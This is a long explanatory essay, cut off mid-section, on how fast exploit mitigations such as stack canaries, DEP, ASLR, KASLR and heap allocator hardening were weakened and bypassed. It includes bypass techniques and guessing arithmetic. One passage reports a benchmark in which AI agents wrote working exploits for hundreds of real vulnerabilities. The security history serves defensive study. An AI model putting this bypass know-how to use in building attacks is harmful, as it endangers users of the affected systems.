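# How fast AI vulnerability discovery could erode the lifespan of exploit mitigations

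## What do exploit mitigations do, and when has one worn out?

An exploit mitigation makes a flaw in software (a vulnerability) harder to turn into a working attack (an exploit) without removing the flaw itself. Mainstream phones, browsers and operating systems now ship with several mitigations switched on. People have been getting past these defences since the 1990s, sometimes overnight and sometimes after many years. AI agents, which are language models that run programs and work through long tasks by themselves, can now write exploits too. Whether they will shorten the useful life of mitigations depends partly on when a mitigation counts as worn out, which is hard to define, as the two oldest widespread mitigations show.

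### From a flaw to an attack

Most of these defences deal with memory corruption, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. It usually occurs in programs written in C and C++, languages that leave it to the programmer to keep every access within bounds. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a name and never checks the length of what a user types. A 200-byte name will overwrite the memory next to it. The program usually crashes. But if the overwritten bytes determine which instructions the processor runs next, an attacker who chooses the 200 bytes carefully can take over the program.

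Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, in *SoK* (2026), surveyed decades of such attacks and mapped their usual route. It starts with a bad pointer, a stored memory address that leads somewhere it should not, such as past the end of an object or into memory the program has already freed. The attacker uses that pointer to read or write some memory without authorisation. From there the attacker may leak secrets, inject new code, reuse code already in the program, or change the program's data without changing the order of its instructions. Few real attacks follow this route straight through. An attacker often uses one flaw to learn where things are in memory and another to write there.

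A vulnerability on its own is therefore "not yet an attack", as Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) put it in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents turn vulnerabilities into attacks. A mitigation blocks one step in that process. Its main advantage over fixing bugs is that it can work without anyone knowing where the flaw is.

Vendors fix bugs one at a time, usually after somebody has found them. Cowan, Pu and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *StackGuard* that any single buffer overflow (the spill in the example above) is fairly simple to repair, yet the attacks had continued for a decade after the Morris worm of 1988 made them notorious. In 2011, Microsoft's *Security Science* blog still presented mitigations as the answer to "unknown or unpatched" flaws. More thorough protection existed, but it slowed programs down. One experimental compiler checked every memory access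 against the true size of the object, which made programs 3 to 30 times slower, according to a later talk by Cowan, also titled *StackGuard*. A mitigation can slow programs far less because it does not have to stop every attacker. Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues (2014) noted in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* that attackers often leave a vulnerability alone when an exploit would cost more to build than it could earn.

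### Stack canaries

When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it should resume afterwards. This return address sits in a region of memory called the stack, close to the function's own variables. An overflow in one of those variables can overwrite the return address with one the attacker chose. Few attackers used this technique until August 1996, when a hacker using the name Aleph One published what Cowan calls a cookbook for it. These attacks then became rampant.

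Cowan (1997) announced a countermeasure, StackGuard, on the Bugtraq security mailing list on 18 December 1997. It was a change of under a hundred lines to a C compiler, which an intern had written in a few days. StackGuard made each function place a known value between its variables and the return address, and check that value before returning. If the value had changed, the program stopped. The value was called a "canary", after the birds that miners carried underground. The scheme works if the attacker tries to overwrite the return address by writing through everything in between, and cannot guess the canary.

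The next morning, Newsham (1997) objected on the same list that StackGuard protected only the return address, so an overflow could still damage other variables or data elsewhere in memory. Cowan agreed within hours and defended the narrower claim that the tool stopped most of the attacks he had been able to obtain. In 1999 another researcher got past the canary by corrupting other bookkeeping data that the compiler had left exposed next to it, and Cowan's team responded by tying the canary to the return address.

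Microsoft built the same defence into its own compiler in 2003, and by 8 September of that year *Defeating the Stack Based Buffer Overflow Prevention Mechanism* (Litchfield, 2003) described several ways around the version in Windows Server 2003. One lasting problem was that a function checks its canary only when it finishes. Microsoft's *Software Defense* (2013) describes how attackers provoked an error before the check and took control through the error-handling records, which 32-bit Windows kept on the same stack. Microsoft first responded with a list of permitted error handlers, but a single browser plug-in built without the list could undo this protection. Windows Vista's first service pack added a stronger check but left it off by default. Ordinary applications got it by default only if their developers built them for Windows 8 or later.

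Field data suggest that this defence worked, even though it needed repeated fixes. Batchelder and colleagues found that stack corruption accounted for 54.2 percent of the exploited remote-code-execution flaws in Microsoft products in 2007 and 5.0 percent in 2013. Such flaws let an attacker run their own code on somebody else's machine. They credit canaries and the related checks, but also better tools for finding stack bugs before release, and nobody has separated the two effects. Part of the fall in stack corruption's share also reflects the growth of other kinds of attack. According to Cowan, attackers moved, as they always do, to "the next soft target", chiefly the heap, which is the memory a program requests while it runs.

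The canary's own gaps never fully closed either. Microsoft acknowledged in 2013 that the check typically covered fewer than 10 percent of a program's functions and could not catch a write that left the canary intact. *Exploitation Mitigations* (2023), a running list of defences kept by the security firm NCC Group, recorded that a widely used compiler had been failing to protect one class of variables on 64-bit Arm processors.

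### Non-executable memory

A canary guards the return address. Non-executable memory blocks the next step of the classic attack, in which the hijacked program jumps to instructions that the attacker has supplied as data. The processor refuses to run anything from memory that holds data, so those instructions never execute. This defense assumes that attackers must bring their own code.

The assumption failed almost at once, and the defence's own author showed why. On 13 April, the programmer Solar Designer posted an improved patch for a non-executable stack in *2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec* (1997). By 6 June, *Non-executable stack patch* (1997), by the same author, explained that an attacker could get round it, and *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* (1997) followed on 10 August with a working demonstration. A running program already has plenty of useful code in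 memory, including the standard libraries that nearly every program loads, so an attacker who controls the return address can point it there without injecting anything. This is called code reuse. Its later and more general form, return-oriented programming, chains together short fragments of existing code to do whatever the attacker needs.

Microsoft nevertheless included non-executable memory in Windows XP Service Pack 2, released to computer makers on 6 August 2004, and called it Data Execution Prevention, or DEP (Microsoft, 2004). Coverage was limited at first. The hardware form needed a processor that supported it, and the default setting protected only Windows' own system programs and applications that opted in, according to *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to the release (Andersen and Abella, 2004).

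### Three dates in the life of a defence

A way around DEP was known seven years before it shipped, yet DEP still hindered attackers for years afterwards. Three different events can mark the end of a mitigation's lifespan. The *first weakness* is the publication of a flaw in the mitigation's design. The *first bypass* is the first exploit that succeeds against a shipping product with the mitigation on. *Routine bypass* begins when getting past the mitigation becomes a normal step in attacks. Lifespan is measured from first shipment to one of these events, so a lifespan figure means little unless the event is stated.

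The first weakness in DEP on Windows was reported less than six months after release. In a listing dated 29 January 2005, Anisimov (2005) reported that researchers had defeated both DEP and the heap protection in the same service pack. The weakness was older than the product if one counts the general idea of code reuse. In *NX*, presented at a security conference that year, Maynor (2005) called non-executable memory "a speed bump and not a stop sign".

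The first bypass took far longer. It came no later than November 2008, more than four years after DEP shipped, when the Conficker worm began to spread through Windows machines, eventually infecting millions of them. Conficker switched DEP off using code that the victim process had already loaded. It entered through a stack flaw that canaries miss, in which the write ran backwards, away from the canary, so it got past both of the defences described here.

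Even then, the technique took time to become common. In January 2010 Microsoft's *Reports of DEP being bypassed* (2010) confirmed that a commercial exploit, shared with a limited group of security vendors and government response teams, worked against Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP with DEP enabled. Every real attack on that flaw that Microsoft had seen still targeted Internet Explorer 6. In September attackers used return-oriented programming against Adobe Reader, relying on one library that always loaded at a predictable address, as Microsoft's *Use EMET 2.0 to block Adobe Reader and Acrobat 0-day exploit* (2010) explained. Securelist's *Adobe Reader zero-day attack* said its analyst had been expecting wider use of the method for a while, because Windows 7 was gaining ground. By January 2012 the technique was a regular feature of the annual Pwn2Own hacking contest and of real attacks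 on everyday software, according to Ars Technica's *New Microsoft security defense to take aim at potent exploit technique* (2012).

DEP lasted less than six months until the first weakness, a little over four years until the first bypass and roughly seven and a half years until bypasses became routine. The last figure is the least certain, since the 2012 article describes bypasses that were already routine, and one could argue for 2010. Attackers do not seem to have spent those years searching for ideas, since the idea had been public since 1997. Easier victims were plentiful, and attackers had little reason to do the extra work until better-protected systems became common. A mitigation's lifespan also depends on the platform as much as on the technique. By NCC Group's list, Android gained a non-executable stack and heap only with version 2.3, which came out after the Adobe Reader attacks.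 Anyone who wants to combine such histories into a half-life, the time by which half of a group of mitigations have been bypassed, first has to decide which dates to use.

### What a bypassed defence is still worth

Solar Designer thought the patch was still worth using even though it could be bypassed. In 1997, Solar Designer argued that code reuse required the attacker to know exactly which version of a library the victim had. A wrong guess would crash the victim's browser, and the user probably wouldn't return to the same web page many times. On a server the attacker might get more attempts, but each one took time and gave an administrator a chance to notice. Solar Designer (1998) ended a message to Bugtraq the following February by saying that the patch could be bypassed, that there was still a reason to use it, and that known overflows should still be fixed.

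Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* (2010) assessed DEP together with address space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads code and data at random addresses to hide the code an attacker hopes to reuse. Roger, a Microsoft blogger, summarized the purpose of both as raising the cost of developing an exploit and lowering the return on it. Attackers could already get past the pair in browsers and third-party applications, but Microsoft knew of no remote exploit that did so against the services built into Windows.

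The number of remote-code-execution flaws that attackers exploited in Microsoft products fell by 70 percent between 2010 and 2013, and Microsoft thought continued improvements to DEP, ASLR and similar defences were a likely cause. Microsoft was assessing its own defences, and software makers were improving their coding practices over the same period, so the figure is at best suggestive evidence that the mitigations caused the drop. It does rule out the idea that DEP's effect ended with its first bypass in 2008. Batchelder and colleagues add that the remaining exploits were increasingly zero-days, attacks on flaws for which no fix yet exists. They suggest that as exploits grew more expensive, their makers had more reason to sell them exclusively and early. On that reading, the mitigations reduced the number of attackers, and those who remained were better funded.

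Engineers sometimes classify defences by strength as friction, which makes an exploit tedious to build, or barriers, which remove a capability the exploit needs. It is an open question whether this distinction holds in practice, because DEP removed the ability to run injected code and attackers found a substitute.

The distinction matters now because tedious work does not deter AI agents. Wang and colleagues gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers the flaw, and two hours apiece to build a working exploit. With standard defences switched off, two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded on 157 and 120 respectively. Switching on defences such as canaries and ASLR cut the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

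Automated search may not bring all three dates forward equally. It has little to gain on the first weakness, since a mailing list could find StackGuard's in a night. There is more room to shorten the time between first weakness and routine bypass, which was seven years for DEP. If a shortage of skilled labour held attackers back in those years, AI should shorten the wait by making that labour cheaper. If they were waiting for easier targets to run out, AI would change much less until that happens.

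## How long did address space layout randomization hold?

Attackers got past non-executable memory by reusing code already in memory, which works only if they know the code's address. In the 1990s that was easy, because every copy of a program loaded its libraries at the same addresses. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads code at random addresses, so an exploit that carries a fixed address jumps to the wrong place and usually crashes the program. ASLR works only if attackers can neither easily guess the right address nor find it out. Within about three years of its introduction, researchers showed that guessing could defeat it on 32-bit machines, and leaked addresses have undermined it on 64-bit machines too.

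### What moves, and how often

ASLR began in 2001 as part of PaX, a set of patches that hardened the Linux kernel. PaX's author, who goes by pipacs, coined the name that July, according to the timeline in isopenbsdsecu.re's *ASLR*. The design divides a program's memory into three areas, one for the program's own code and heap, one for shared libraries, and one for the stack. Each time a program starts, the kernel shifts each area by its own random offset. Everything within an area moves together, so if one library function sits 5,000 bytes after another, it still does after the shift.

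Entropy, the number of random bits an attacker must guess, measures how well address space layout randomization hides the locations of code and data. With n bits there are 2^n possible positions. A 32-bit address has little room for random bits. Its lowest 12 bits give the position inside a 4-kilobyte page, the smallest block the system can relocate, and PaX did not randomize the top four bits, so that programs could obtain large unbroken stretches of memory. That left 16 random bits, or 65,536 positions, for the libraries, while the stack got 24 bits.

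Systems differ in how often they randomize addresses. *ASLR* (2007), an article on a Windows debugging site, explains that Windows Vista moved programs and libraries only when the machine restarted, but moved the stack and heap at each launch. An attacker who learned an address in a library could therefore keep using it until the next reboot. KASLR, the kernel's version, also randomizes once per boot because moving a running kernel is impractical. Randomizing at every program start still leaves a gap, because many servers handle visitors by copying a running process, and the copies inherit its layout. OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, closes this gap in several of its network programs by starting each helper process afresh, a practice that began with its remote-login server in 2004.

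### From a patch to a default

PaX was an add-on that users had to seek out. OpenBSD's developers describe their version 3.4 as the first widely used system to provide ASLR by default, and *Converting OpenBSD to PIE* (Stumpf, 2015) dates its library randomization to November 2003. Linux followed in June 2005 with version 2.6.12, as a reader noted in a comment under *2.6.12 kernel released* (2005) on LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Windows Vista brought ASLR to ordinary desktops when it went on sale in January 2007.

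The early versions were weak. LWN's *Address space randomization in 2.6* reported that the first Linux patches moved the libraries within a range of one megabyte, which allows only 256 positions. It also reported that the patches met surprising hostility on the public mailing lists. Arjan van de Ven, who wrote them, replied that he wanted to test the machinery first and could increase the randomness later. Microsoft's *Alleged Bugs in Windows Vista’s ASLR Implementation* conceded that Vista also had only 256 positions for program images, and Symantec (2007) measured the release version and found flaws that reduced its effectiveness. Two more weaknesses in the Linux version were public by April 2009. Edge (2009) wrote in *Linux ASLR vulnerabilities* that researchers were apparently not reporting such problems to the kernel developers, or the developers were not acting on them.

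Some less widely used operating systems have been slow to adopt ASLR. FreeBSD turned it on by default only in 2023, and *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* (2026) adds it to OSv, a minimal operating system that runs a single application.

### The arithmetic of guessing

An attacker who cannot learn an address has to guess it, and the number of guesses needed depends on whether the layout changes between tries. If the layout stays fixed, each wrong guess rules out one position. With n bits of entropy, the chance of success within x tries is then x/2^n, and the attacker needs about 2^(n−1) tries on average. If the system draws a new layout after every failure, the attacker learns nothing from earlier guesses. The chance of success within x tries is then 1 − (1 − 2^−n)^x, and the average rises to 2^n. With 16 bits, the average is 32,768 tries against a fixed layout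 and 65,536 against a changing one. Even redrawing the layout after every failure therefore only doubles the average number of tries, as one extra bit of entropy would.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) measured how long it takes to defeat ASLR by guessing in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. They added a buffer overflow to the Apache web server, modelled on a real one in an Oracle add-on, and ran the server on a 32-bit Linux machine with PaX's ASLR and non-executable memory switched on. Their attack needed no stack address, so they had to guess only the 16 random bits in the libraries' location. Apache's helper processes shared one memory layout and a wrong guess crashed only one of them, so the guessing could continue. In ten runs, the attack took 216 seconds on average to succeed, ranging from 29 to 810 seconds.

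That average works out to roughly 150 guesses a second. The speed was partly due to the set-up, since the two machines sat on the same fast local network and the server allowed 150 helpers to run at once. Each guess would take longer across the internet, but even a search a hundred times slower would end in about six hours.

PaX's developers expected crashes to reveal an attacker's guessing, and their design document recommends pairing ASLR with a monitor that reacts to crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help much. They argued that an administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and that a monitor that shut the server down would let anyone take a website offline. If the monitor stepped in at ten crashes a minute, the attacker could make nine guesses a minute. The monitor would still slow the attack considerably, since the average search takes two and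 a half days at that rate.

"On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" (2004) concluded that ASLR on 32-bit machines did little more than slow the spread of worms slightly. Linux kernel developer Ingo Molnar took a similar view in 2005 but counted it in ASLR's favour. LWN quoted him calling randomization "mainly a tool to degrade the economy of automated remote attacks".

Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was the move to 64-bit addresses, which they expected to leave at least 40 bits to randomize. At the speed they measured, an attack on 40 bits would take more than a century. Shipped systems have randomized fewer bits. Na, Emer and Yan (2023), in *Penetrating Shields*, put 64-bit ASLR at between 19 bits on Windows and 28 bits for the Linux heap. The 2004 attack would cover 19 bits in about half an hour and 28 bits in ten days, though it would cause some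 260,000 crashes in the first case and 134 million in the second. Entropy can also shrink by accident. Linux 5.18, released in May 2022, began placing large files on 2-megabyte boundaries for speed, and the standard C library was by then large enough to be affected. The library's entropy fell from 28 bits to 19, and on many 32-bit systems its address was no longer randomized at all.

### What one leaked address gives away

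Attackers rarely need to guess if they can find an address leak, a flaw that reveals where something lies in memory. Because ASLR shifts a whole area by a single offset, one leaked address is enough to locate everything in that area. The attacker subtracts the item's position in their own copy of the library from the leaked address to get the secret offset, then adds that offset to the position of any other function in the area. The leak removes all of the area's entropy, whether it was sixteen bits or forty. PaX's documentation acknowledged that code-reuse attacks become fully reliable once the target leaks the addresses they need.

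The idea of using leaked memory to defeat ASLR is almost as old as ASLR itself. Shacham and colleagues cite a June 2002 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* that showed how to recover PaX's library offset from data left on the stack. In the last revision of their ASLR document, dated March 2003 in PaX's files, PaX's developers wrote that little research on countering ASLR existed. They also predicted that flaws that only let an attacker read memory, until then a minor nuisance, might help in exploiting other flaws. They were right, and in 2012 the security researcher Fermin Serna gave a conference talk titled "The info leak era on software exploitation".

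Finding a leaked address takes a different kind of effort from guessing one. Guessing happens on the victim's machine, where each failure can leave a trace, and skill does little to reduce the number of tries. Finding a leak takes skill, but attackers can search in private on their own copy of the software. AI agents have already bypassed ASLR in some controlled tests, and they could make leaks easier to find without improving the odds of a blind guess.

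Defenders have tried shuffling code more finely, so that one leaked address reveals less. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) treats this as a cure for the single-leak problem. It helps, but a flaw that lets an attacker read memory freely may also let them read the shuffled code, and Jacobs and colleagues note that it took researchers over a decade to show that randomizing code alone could not stop code reuse. Shacham and colleagues pointed out that reordering functions does not make any single function's address harder to guess. OpenBSD has gone furthest with shuffling. Since 2017 it has reassembled its kernel in a random order before every boot, and it has since made program code unreadable on several kinds of processor.

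### The kernel is harder to hide

An attacker who controls an ordinary program often targets the operating system's kernel next, because the kernel controls everything else. Kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) randomizes the kernel's location in memory. *Speculose* (2018) dates it to Vista on Windows, version 10.8 of Apple's OS X (2012) and version 3.14 of Linux (2014), and notes that Linux enabled it by default only from version 4.12. The kernel's position has low entropy, which *Speculose* gives as 9 bits (512 possible positions) for Linux and 18 bits for Windows 10.

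The strongest criticism of kernel address space layout randomization came in March 2013, before Linux had adopted it. spender, a developer of grsecurity, another set of kernel hardening patches, published it with remarks from pipacs. spender (2013), in *KASLR*, argued that the kernel moves only once per boot and that a single pointer into it reveals its position. Apple's iOS used only 8 bits of randomness to choose that position. Pointers into the kernel also leaked often. One researcher had recently found 21 information leaks in Linux, and a PaX tool had found another that dated from 1995. spender predicted at least one usable leak for every usable flaw in a kernel.

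Kees Cook of Google, who brought KASLR to Linux, did not dispute most of this. His patches built on a 2011 proposal by Dan Rosenberg, as LWN's *Kernel address space layout randomization* recounts. *Linux Kernel ASLR* (Cook, 2013) described ASLR as a "statistical defense" whose benefits were more limited inside the kernel. In a message to the developers' mailing list that April, which LWN (2013) reproduced, Cook acknowledged that leaks were common and the entropy was low. His case for KASLR rested on attackers who see few leaks because they come in over the network or control only a sandboxed program. A reader made the same point under spender's post, and spender replied that other defences would protect those cases equally well without failing at the first leaked pointer. Both sides agreed, in effect, that KASLR offered little protection against an unsandboxed program on the same machine.

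### Leaks through shared hardware

A developer can fix a software leak once somebody finds it. Hardware leaks are harder to fix because they come from the features that make processors fast. Programs on one machine share caches, small stores of recently used data that the processor can read faster than main memory. A program can therefore time its own memory accesses to infer something about the memory layout of other programs or the kernel, without reading data it isn't allowed to see.

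*Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR* (2013) applied timing attacks to KASLR on Windows 7 and Linux, on several Intel processors. More such attacks followed in 2016. In *Implications Of ASLR Side-Channel Attacks*, O'Callahan (2016) judged a new one that used an Intel memory feature to be much stronger than its predecessors, and guessed that many more remained to be found. In *The never ending war in the stack and the reincarnation of ROP*, Nader, Calvet and Fernandez (2020) describe a 2016 technique that located the kernel in 60 milliseconds and another that worked on 22 processor designs. These attacks generally require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine, for instance through a web page's script, which someone probing a server from outside usually cannot do. The paper's conclusion that ASLR was finished as a protection therefore goes too far.

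*Oreo* (2024) found that randomizing more address bits did not protect Linux against attacks through the hardware, which left both the standard version and the one with more randomized bits with zero bits of entropy. Linux's main countermeasure, kernel page-table isolation, has kept the kernel's memory better separated from that of ordinary programs since early 2018. It does not stop leaks through the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses which instructions come next.

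The processor's guessing also threatens other mitigations. A processor runs ahead along the path it predicts a program will take and discards the results if the prediction is wrong. Traces remain in the cache, however, and an attacker may be able to detect them by timing memory accesses. Na and colleagues asked which defences would fail if an attacker used such traces to learn a secret and then used a memory flaw to get past the defence. Testing a guess at the secret this way does not crash the program, because the processor discards the failure, so PaX's crash monitor would not detect the attempt.

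Of the 20 defences classified, 10 were judged likely vulnerable because they rely on a secret that an attacker could copy. ASLR is one of them, since anyone who knows the offset can write a correct address. Stack canaries and Arm's pointer authentication, which stores a short signature in a pointer's unused bits, also rely on such a secret. The other ten keep their checking data where a memory flaw cannot alter it. For example, Intel's CET protects a second copy of return addresses, and an attacker gains nothing by learning what that copy contains.

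Na and colleagues then broke three of the ten defenses they had classed as vulnerable: canaries on an ordinary Intel server processor and two academic designs for protecting the heap. Their victim programs were synthetic and contained both the memory flaw and the code that leaked the secret, so the demonstrations show that the weakness is real but give little indication of how often attackers could use it. The ten also included memory tagging, which labels memory and pointers and compares the labels, but they could not model it because no public document described the hardware in enough detail. One design that hides addresses, Morpheus, looked safe from guessing because it uses 60 random bits and redraws them every 50 milliseconds, which by their estimate leaves time for about 18 guesses.

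### Dating the failures

ASLR reached different systems years apart, so the table gives several starting points, using the dates that the record supports best.

| Event | ASLR | KASLR |
|---|---|---|
| First shipment | PaX, 2001; OpenBSD, 2003; Linux, 2005; Windows, 2007 | Windows, 2007; Apple, 2012; Linux, 2014 |
| First weakness | June 2002 | 2013 |
| First bypass | No later than September 2010, on Windows | Uncertain |
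| Routine bypass | About 2012 | No single date |

ASLR's first weakness appeared eleven months after the first PaX version and more than a year before any widely used system turned the defence on by default. The 2004 Apache attack does not count as a first bypass because Shacham and colleagues planted the flaw themselves. The Adobe Reader attack of September 2010 is a safer candidate, although it avoided the randomization by using a library that had never opted in. Such libraries were common because developers using Microsoft's 2008 tools had to request randomization explicitly. Measured from Vista's release, ASLR lasted a little under four years until that attack and about five years until bypasses became routine in 2012. The 2012 date is based on Serna's talk and the same January press report that dates routine bypass of DEP, so it could be off by a year or two.

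KASLR has no clear single lifespan. Its first published weakness came about six years after Vista but a year before KASLR reached Linux, so by that measure the Linux version had a negative lifespan. The fast hardware attacks of 2016 revealed the kernel's position, which is only part of a working exploit. If the measure is routine bypass, Cook's account suggests that an unconfined program on a Linux machine could often find the kernel from the day KASLR shipped there. KASLR has lasted much longer against attackers inside a tight sandbox or across a network, so averaging the two cases would be misleading.

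Both defences still ship mainly because they have so few drawbacks. In 2011 pipacs remarked that when ASLR works "we got it for free basically", and that when it fails nothing is lost. Two years later he called it a temporary measure that had survived so long because the industry had failed to deploy anything better. ASLR still forces attackers to find a leak as well as a memory corruption flaw, or one flaw that provides both, and it disrupts mass attacks that rely on one fixed address. spender rejected "better than nothing" as a reason to ship a defence. Operating system vendors evidently disagree, though according to isopenbsdsecu.re they now focus less on adding randomness and more on flaws that remain exploitable when an attacker can already read some memory.

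## How long did heap randomization and allocator hardening hold?

ASLR moves a program's heap as one block, so adjacent objects stay adjacent. An attacker who can write past the end of one object can therefore corrupt the next without knowing any address. To stop that, defenders have had to harden the allocator, the code that allocates and frees heap memory.

A program asks the allocator for a number of bytes and receives the address of a free slot. Once the program frees the slot, the allocator can reuse it for another request. *DieHarder* (Novark and Berger, 2010) compared the allocators of Windows, Linux, FreeBSD and OpenBSD and found that nearly all were designed for speed and compact memory use, without a focus on security. Fast allocators tend to be predictable. The Windows and Linux allocators kept free slots on a list, called a freelist, and freelist allocators commonly hand out the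 most recently freed slot first.

A predictable heap makes two common flaws much more useful to attackers. A heap overflow writes past the end of an object, so the attacker needs something valuable to lie there. A use-after-free occurs when a program keeps using a memory slot it has already freed, so the attacker needs their own data to fill that slot. Attackers can arrange either situation by requesting and freeing objects in a suitable order. In 2007 the researcher Alexander Sotirov showed how a web page's script could do this inside a browser, and called the method "heap feng shui".

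Allocators can resist exploitation by checking their own records for damage, placing objects at random, or keeping objects of different types apart.

### Checking the allocator's records

Windows and Linux stored the allocator's records, such as the size of each slot and the pointers that link the freelist, beside the program's data. An overflow could corrupt them, and since every program had the same kinds of records, one technique worked against many programs. Solar Designer described the first such attack in 2000, which used a corrupt image to take over the Netscape browser.

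Microsoft added two checks to the heap allocator in Windows XP Service Pack 2, in August 2004. The allocator confirmed that neighbouring freelist entries pointed back at each other, and it verified a random one-byte "cookie" in an object's header when the program freed that object. The checks relied on attackers being unable to avoid the fields they covered. The January 2005 listing that reported the defeat of DEP also described a way past these checks. According to Novark and Berger, a second list of free slots had no such protection, and the allocator did not check the cookie consistently. The cookie also had only 256 possible values, so an attacker with repeated tries could guess it.

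Windows Vista did better because its allocator scrambled the whole header with a random 32-bit value and had to unscramble it before every use, so it could no longer skip the check. By 2010 Novark and Berger judged that this had effectively ended simple overflows into the allocator's records, though they regarded it as a patch on a design flaw. OpenBSD had removed the flaw in 2008 by moving the records to a separate region of memory. In 2012 Windows 8 added random placement of small objects and more guard pages, which are gaps in memory that crash a program when it touches them.

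The GNU C library, which supplies the allocator for most Linux programs, began protecting the pointers in its simplest freelists with version 2.32 in August 2020. It mixes each pointer with bits of the address where the pointer is stored. Those bits are secret because ASLR randomizes them, and it was known at release that a leaked heap address would reveal them.

The Linux kernel encrypts its own freelist pointers in a similar way. *Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares 121 public kernel exploits released since 2015 with 51 defences. Only one of the five exploits that overwrote a freelist pointer got past the encryption. The sample is small partly because attackers had other targets. For example, 48 exploits overwrote function pointers in ordinary heap objects, which the encryption does not cover. Checks with no secret fared worse.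 Linux once guarded the records of each user's privileges with a fixed number, and all 12 exploits that overwrote those records could get past the check by writing the same number back. The developers removed it in version 6.7.

### Placing objects at random

The case for placing heap objects at random came from research on reliability. *DieHard* (Berger and Zorn, 2006) describes an allocator that scatters objects across a heap at least twice as large as the program needs, so that a stray write will probably land on empty space. If a fraction F/H of the heap is free, an overflow covering O objects misses all live data with probability (F/H)^O, so a one-object overflow in a heap one-eighth full is harmless 87.5 percent of the time.

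Those odds protect better against accidents than against attacks, because an attacker can try again and create more targets. Suppose a heap has 2,000 slots, half of them in use, and an overflow reaches one slot beyond its source. The chance of hitting a given object is 1 in 2,000. If the attacker first creates 100 equally useful targets, the chance of hitting one rises to 1 − (1999/2000)^100, or about 5 percent, by Novark and Berger's formula. Over ten attempts, each against a fresh layout, it rises to about 39 percent. As with guessing addresses, a server usually allows more attempts than a browser.

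Random placement helps even less against a use-after-free. An overflow that misses its target may crash the program, but an attacker waiting for a freed slot to be reused can keep making valid requests. OpenBSD's allocator delayed reuse by putting each freed slot in one of 16 positions at random. Each later free had a 1 in 16 chance of releasing it, so the attacker waited 16 frees on average. OpenBSD also placed each new object at random in one of the first 16 free slots on a page. If an attacker got the overflowing object and its target onto the same page, the target still had an even chance of being the later of the two, which is enough for a long overflow.

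Novark and Berger's allocator, DieHarder, randomized placement and reuse across the whole heap. It ran 20 percent slower than OpenBSD's allocator on average in processor-heavy benchmarks, but they found no significant slowdown in Firefox compared with the standard Linux allocator. Developers of mainstream systems chose versions with less overhead. Since 2016 the Linux kernel has been able to shuffle the order of free slots in each new slab, a block of memory divided into equal slots. The even chance that Novark and Berger had calculated for OpenBSD also applies here, so the weakness was public six years before Linux added the defence.

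The shuffle has done little to stop published exploits. Hu and colleagues found that 66 of the 68 published exploits that rearranged objects within one cache (a set of slabs that serves one size or type of object) could bypass it. grsecurity's *How AUTOSLAB Changes the Memory Unsafety Game* calls such measures fragile, though grsecurity sells a competing defence. The randomized allocator that the Windows kernel adopted in 2020 seems to have fared similarly. splintersfury's *Mitigation Timeline*, an anonymous website, reports that attackers' success rates rose back above 90 percent once they filled memory with thousands of copies of an object. It gives no measurements, but the method is consistent with the arithmetic above.

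### Keeping types apart

Type separation limits which objects can reuse a freed slot. If a slot that once held a network record can only ever hold another network record, an attacker can do far less with a use-after-free. This protection requires type groups narrow enough that the flawed object shares its group with nothing useful to the attacker, and memory that never passes from one group to another.

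Apple went furthest among the large vendors. In 2021 it introduced kalloc_type with iOS 15, an interface kernel code uses to request memory for a stated type. By iOS 16 Apple had converted an estimated 95 percent of the iOS kernel code to use it, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?*, and Macs received it with macOS Ventura. Apple runs no public contest for bypasses of kalloc_type, so there is no first-bypass date to compare with those for Linux.

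Since 2020, Google has paid researchers who break into its test servers through the Linux kernel. On 10 August 2022, *Making Linux Kernel Exploit Cooking Harder* (Vela, 2022) announced that Google would also test defences this way. Google built a kernel with experimental heap mitigations, chosen to hinder 9 of the 10 vulnerabilities and 10 of the 13 exploits it had received over the previous year. It offered an extra $21,000 to anyone who clearly bypassed them.

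Researchers bypassed the mitigations within ten months. Google's *Learnings from kCTF VRP's 42 Linux kernel exploits submissions* (2023) reported that every submission that did so exploited flaws in io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up input and output. Google did not say how many there were. Over the previous year, 60 percent of all submissions had exploited io_uring, and Google had paid about $1 million in rewards for them. Google responded by limiting io_uring in its own products, which left attackers fewer flaws to exploit but did not strengthen the heap. It also said it would ask researchers to publish their exploit code, and it renamed the programme kernelCTF.

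The next set of defences lasted an even shorter time. Google's hardened kernel of June 2023 kept fixed-size objects apart from variable-size ones. It also included SLAB_VIRTUAL, which prevents addresses used for one kind of object from being reused for another. Kim, Lee and Yun of the Korean university KAIST (*One shot, Triple kill*) wrote an exploit for Google's ordinary kernel on 20 and 21 June, using a flaw whose fix was already public, and published it on 27 July. It also worked on the hardened kernel. Every object they needed happened to be of variable size, so the split did not separate them. They concluded that any such division fails unless it is fine-grained enough.

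Google then added randomized caches. The kernel keeps 16 copies of each general-purpose cache and picks one based on which code requests the memory and a random number drawn at startup. Two unrelated pieces of code share a copy about once in 16 times, and the assignment stays fixed until the machine restarts, so an unlucky attacker gains nothing by retrying before then. Google also changed the rules so that a bypass counted only if it worked in at least 70 percent of runs, which excluded exploits that relied on luck.

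Randomized caches held for longer. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a kernelCTF exploit that defeated both randomized caches and SLAB_VIRTUAL. It used a flaw that had been in Linux since 2005 and was fixed in version 6.16, in 2025. The fix came roughly two years after Google adopted randomized caches, but other researchers may have bypassed them sooner.

### Did separation outlast randomization?

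One would expect random placement to wear out faster than separation by type, because an attacker can overcome randomness with more attempts or more targets, but neither helps against a firm boundary. Hu and colleagues' counts are the best available test of this. The first three rows below cover exploits that rearrange objects within a cache, and the last covers exploits that work across caches.

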